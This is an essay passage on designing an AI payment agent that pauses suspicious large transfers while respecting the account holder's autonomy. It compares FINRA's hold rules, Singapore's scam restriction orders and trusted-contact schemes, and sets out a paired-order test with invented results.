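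The first four responses leave the final decision with her, so the agent can reasonably use expected loss to choose among them. A refusal takes the decision away from her, and a probability doesn't give the agent the right to do that. That right might come from the law, the interests of other people, or a rule she made for herself, such as a gambler's ban on betting sites. Without it, the agent should carry out the order once she has heard the concern and any agreed hold has ended.

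### Wording the reply

At 2 a.m. the agent can't tell whether the woman is being defrauded, acting in anger or buying a house, so its first message has to suit all three cases. It might write, with the actual payee's name in place of J. Marsh, "This would send £40,000, almost all your savings, to an account in the name of J. Marsh, which you haven't paid before. Is that who you mean to pay?" The replies below assume that in March she set a rule to wait until 10 a.m. before sending large sums to new payees, unless she has already confirmed their details.

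| Her answer | Respectful reply | Condescending reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived: "Yes, it's the safe account my bank opened for me." | "The account belongs to a private person, not your bank. You can check by ringing the number on your card. I'm holding the payment until 10 a.m. under the rule you set in March." | "This is obviously a scam. I've stopped the payment for your own protection. Please be more careful." |
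| Impulsive: "Yes, he's my cousin. My brother isn't getting a penny." | "I'll ask you again at 8 and send it at 10 if you still want to, because you set an overnight wait for new payees. You can cancel at any time." | "You sound upset. Let's discuss this when you've calmed down and can think clearly." |
| Genuine: "Yes, that's my solicitor. She needs the deposit by noon." | "The details match the ones you confirmed with her on Monday, so the overnight wait doesn't apply. I've sent the £40,000." | "Buying a house is a big step. Are you absolutely sure you've thought it through?" |

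The condescending reply to the fraud victim is correct about the scam, but it gives her nothing to check. If the scammer has warned her that staff and software will try to interfere, the reply may strengthen her trust in him. The respectful reply gives her a fact that contradicts his story and a way to verify that fact without him.

With the angry principal, the agent relies on the rule she set and doesn't mention her mood, which it can't observe and she hasn't asked it to manage. If she had set no rule, it could ask once whether she would prefer the payment to go in the morning, and then it should do as she says. The house buyer loses only a few seconds answering one question.

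### Saying openly that a payment is on hold

Each respectful reply that announces a hold also gives the reason for it and when it will end. If a principal wrongly believes that her deposit has been sent, she won't warn the seller that it will be late. If she sees an unexplained delay, she may assume a fault and send the money again from her bank's app. Keeping a hold secret also hides the agent's mistakes, because principals can't complain about holds they don't know about.

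Suspected duress may be an exception, because a robber may be reading the screen. If the agent writes that it has noticed signs of a threat, the robber may punish the user for raising the alarm. As with a duress code, the agent should give a true reason that applies to every order of that kind, such as the overnight wait, and withhold only its suspicion and any call for help.

An agent could abuse this exception by treating any awkward hold as suspected duress. It should therefore use the exception only when it has a duress signal or similarly strong evidence, such as a written threat in her messages; a frightened voice is not enough. The agent should log what it withheld, and somebody should explain it to her over an independent channel once she is safe.

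### American rules for a customer who insists

Suppose the principal has heard the concern, nobody is threatening her, and she still insists on paying a man everyone else believes is a fraudster. American brokerage rules let the firm that holds her money decide what to do next. FINRA sets those rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. If the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting such a customer, or will try to, it may hold the suspect trade or withdrawal, but it doesn't have to.

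A hold can last 15 to 25 business days at first. The firm may add 30 more, for a total of up to 55 (eleven weeks), if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court and still believes exploitation is happening. A state agency can ask for a longer hold. Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may place, extend or end a hold. The firm doesn't have to notify anyone it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. Under guidance that FINRA wants to write into the rule, a firm may restrict a whole account only if it lets legitimate payments, such as regular bills, go through.

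Investigators have often needed more time than these limits allow. In a 2020 FINRA survey, about 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve a case within the 25 business days then permitted. Changes that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC on 13 August would raise the maximum from 55 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, in three steps of 30 business days. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry body, had supported the longer limit in March, but Chris Iacovella, head of another trade group, objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong (InvestmentNews, *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, 2026).

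His objection is strong because a firm could use each new extension only if it had followed up with the authority and received no answer. A customer whose payment was genuine could therefore wait 29 weeks because an overworked agency didn't reply. FINRA accepts that longer holds may cause customers to miss investment opportunities, and that some will see the holds as an imposition on their autonomy, but says it can't estimate how large these effects would be.

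The same filing proposes a new Rule 2166, which would let a firm delay a payment by a customer of any age for up to 10 business days if it reasonably believes that fraud is involved. FINRA had suggested five days in January, but firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps meet her in person. Under the January draft, the firm would have to tell her about the delay and the reason for it within two business days. FINRA wants to give the firm time to speak to her away from the fraudster's influence and persuade her not to pay, though the draft doesn't require the firm to do this. The delay would expire unless a regulator or court extended it. This is close to pure soft paternalism, because the customer still makes the decision after getting the facts and some time.

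On 12 October 2026 the filing was still on FINRA's list of proposals awaiting an SEC decision, which can take up to 240 days from publication. In June the House of Representatives voted 414 to 2 for a bill with a similar aim, which would let mutual funds freeze suspicious withdrawals by older and vulnerable investors, according to InvestmentNews' *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud* (2026). InvestmentNews later reported that the Senate had approved the bill unanimously.

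Other critics think FINRA asks too little of firms. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, points out that most states already require brokers to report suspected exploitation of older people. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, wants clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief and more detailed notices to customers.

### Singapore's restriction orders

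Singapore gives the decision to the police. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, an officer can order banks to restrict a person's banking and credit facilities. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the officer must reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for the scammer's benefit, and that the order is necessary to protect the person. The police can consider information from the family, and they issue orders only as a last resort, as Abdul Aziz (2025) reported for the news agency Bernama.

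An order lasts up to 30 days and the police can renew it five times, for a total of about six months. The restricted person can ask the police for access to money for legitimate needs. She can also appeal, but only to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. Fintech News Singapore calls this "a little unfair" and criticises the lack of independent review.

The police have used the power rarely. They had issued two orders by 20 August 2025, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025), and twelve by 15 February 2026. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), nine of the twelve were still in force, the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had ended because they had reached the maximum of five extensions.

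If each period lasted the full 30 days, those two must have been the first two orders, since no later order could have run for 180 days by then. So the first two people under the law were apparently restricted for as long as it allows, and the restrictions ended without any finding that the danger had passed. Critics can fairly say that six months is a long time to control an adult's money. But the outcome suggests that some victims stay convinced for months, in which case a ten-day delay would not have saved them.

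Ten of the twelve people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten. A member of parliament asked why people had to apply for each withdrawal, when banks could set transaction limits or let regular bills through. The minister replied that banks would need to change their systems significantly, and that the government had decided not to prioritise the work.

On 9 September 2026, Parliament passed amendments (Sun (2026), *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*) aimed mainly at scammers' accounts and at "mules", who let criminals use their accounts. One new order disables a suspect account for up to 30 days, and another can limit a mule's access to banking and other services for up to three years. Appeals again go to the police. By contrast, anyone who challenges an official direction to block a website can go on to an independent tribunal with a judge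 or magistrate, according to Goh Pei Ming, the minister of state who introduced the bill (Goh (2026), *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). It's hard to see why people whose bank accounts are restricted shouldn't get an independent hearing too.

During the debate, members asked for an independent appeal channel and for basic transactions up to a daily cap to be allowed by default. Goh replied that the police would allow people the money they needed for daily life, and that the appeal process needed careful thought because scammers coach people on what to say. To show why speed matters, he described a 68-year-old man whom scammers had tricked into believing he had a remote job. By the time officers reached him, he had sent about S$128,000, 80% of his life savings, and was about to send another S$64,000 that he had borrowed.

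| | FINRA Rule 2165 | Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The firm | The firm | The police |
| Who is covered | People aged 65 or over, and impaired adults | Any adult customer | Anyone likely to pay a scammer |
| What it restricts | The suspect trade or withdrawal | The suspect trade or withdrawal | The person's banking and credit generally |
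| Usual maximum | 55 business days (145 proposed) | 10 business days | 30 days, renewable five times |

An age limit like the one in Rule 2165 would exclude most scam victims but include the group with the largest average losses. In the first half of 2026, 64% of Singapore's scam victims were under 50, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Elderly people made up only 14% of victims but lost the most on average, about S$42,000 each. The police and their partners helped victims avoid at least S$127 million of losses in those six months. If restriction orders remained as rare as before, other interventions must have prevented most of those losses.

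The proposed Rule 2166 is the better model for an agent. The agent should hold only the suspect payment, tell the principal why, and use the time to have a trained person speak to her alone. The hold should end on a fixed date, and the agent should never extend it because someone else hasn't replied. If she still insists after that conversation, the agent should make the payment unless the bank or an authority with legal power stops it. Six months of control over an adult's money may sometimes be justified, but only a public body that answers to courts should have that power, not a company selling software.

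### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a customer names in advance for her broker to call if something seems wrong. FINRA requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get a name when a customer opens an account. The contact can help a firm that can't reach the customer or suspects exploitation or declining mental capacity, but can't trade or make decisions for her. A trusted contact therefore has less power than a second approver, who can at least delay a payment.

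In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42% of investors said they had named a contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall being asked, and 49% said they would be willing to name one. If everyone willing did, about 68% of investors would have a contact. FINRA's filing would let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and apply a customer's choice of contact to all of their accounts. The survey suggests that asking more people would help at least as much as changing the name.

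An agent should let the principal make this choice as privately and freely as the choice of a second approver. The principal should also decide when the agent should contact that person and how much it should reveal. With a message such as "Please ring her today and speak to her alone about a payment", the agent gives the principal's sister enough information to help without disclosing the sum or the payee. The agent should tell the principal before it sends the message, unless she has signalled duress.

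Some contacts will be the wrong people to alert, since a thief or a controlling son could name himself. NASAA asks for clearer rules on verifying contacts, and an agent faces the same problem. The agent should therefore require the same confirmation for a new contact as for a new phone number, and should not alert a contact who would gain from the suspect payment. Having two contacts who don't live together gives the agent someone else to alert.

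### Testing the procedure

The designer should test the whole procedure, including questions, call-backs and waiting periods, before it controls anyone's money. A good test uses pairs of orders that are identical except for one sign of spoofing, deception, haste or coercion. An agent that holds both orders in a pair is reacting to something they share, such as the amount, and an agent that holds neither has missed the sign.

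The test also needs someone to play the principal, because the agent's questions matter as much as its first reaction. The furious principal should confirm the order if asked that night but withdraw it if asked in the morning. The fraud victim should confirm it until she learns who owns the account, and the robber's victim should always confirm it. Testing the agent on a separate set of genuine urgent orders, such as the deposit for the clinic or the ticket out of a violent home, shows how much harm its caution does.

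Here are invented results for 100 pairs of each kind, in which every bad order would cost the principal £40,000.

| Sign | What differs in the bad order | Bad orders stopped | Good orders held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | It comes from another account with the principal's display name | 94 | 3 |
| Deception | The receiving account belongs to a stranger, not her solicitor | 61 | 5 |
| Haste | She thought of the payment after a quarrel, not two weeks ago | 70 | 12 |
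| Coercion | Her messages contain a threat from the payee | 38 | 4 |

The agent stopped 263 of the 400 bad orders, or 66%, and held 24 of the 400 good ones, or 6%. Half of the orders in the test were bad, but very few would be in real use. Suppose 10,000 real orders for £40,000 include 20 deceived, 10 impulsive, 5 spoofed and 1 coerced. At the rates in the table, the agent would stop about 24 of those 36, saving about £970,000, and would hold about 600 genuine orders, or about 25 for every bad order it stopped. The procedure would be worthwhile if the average false hold cost less than about £1,600.

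The designer should measure lost time separately and report the number of missed deadlines and the harm each would have caused, because an average delay can hide serious harm. Suppose the agent held 9 of 100 urgent orders and 3 of those missed their deadlines. The average delay across all the orders might be only a few minutes, even if one of the three was the deposit for the operation.

To check whether the agent treats groups of users differently, testers need further pairs of orders that differ only in a detail that should not matter. They might write the same order in fluent English and in the English of someone still learning the language. Suppose 200 of the 400 good orders were written each way, and the agent held 6 of the fluent ones and 18 of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred tests. With 100 orders of each kind, the same rates would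 give 3 and 9, which could well be luck. A test large enough to measure the overall rate of false holds may therefore be too small to show that the agent treats one group worse.

For coerced orders, the scorer also has to read what appeared on the screen. If a robber could have worked out from the agent's message that his victim had raised the alarm, the agent fails the test even if the payment stopped.

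Some published experiments use parts of this design. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails differed in one clause, Smith and colleagues measured how far lies and threats changed an overseer's decisions, and Akesson and colleagues counted the genuine payments that people abandoned as well as the frauds. None of the three followed an agent from its first question to the end of a hold, so a designer would have to build that part.

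The last stage should use real orders. For some months, the procedure can run in the background and record which payments it would have held, but not delay any. The designer can then compare those records with the payments that principals later cancelled, reported as fraud or confirmed as genuine. This comparison will miss fraud that victims never discover. The designer also can't ethically let a payment go through when the procedure has found strong evidence of fraud, so a person should review those cases immediately. The designer should also repeat the paired test, with some new scenarios, whenever the agent's model or rules change.
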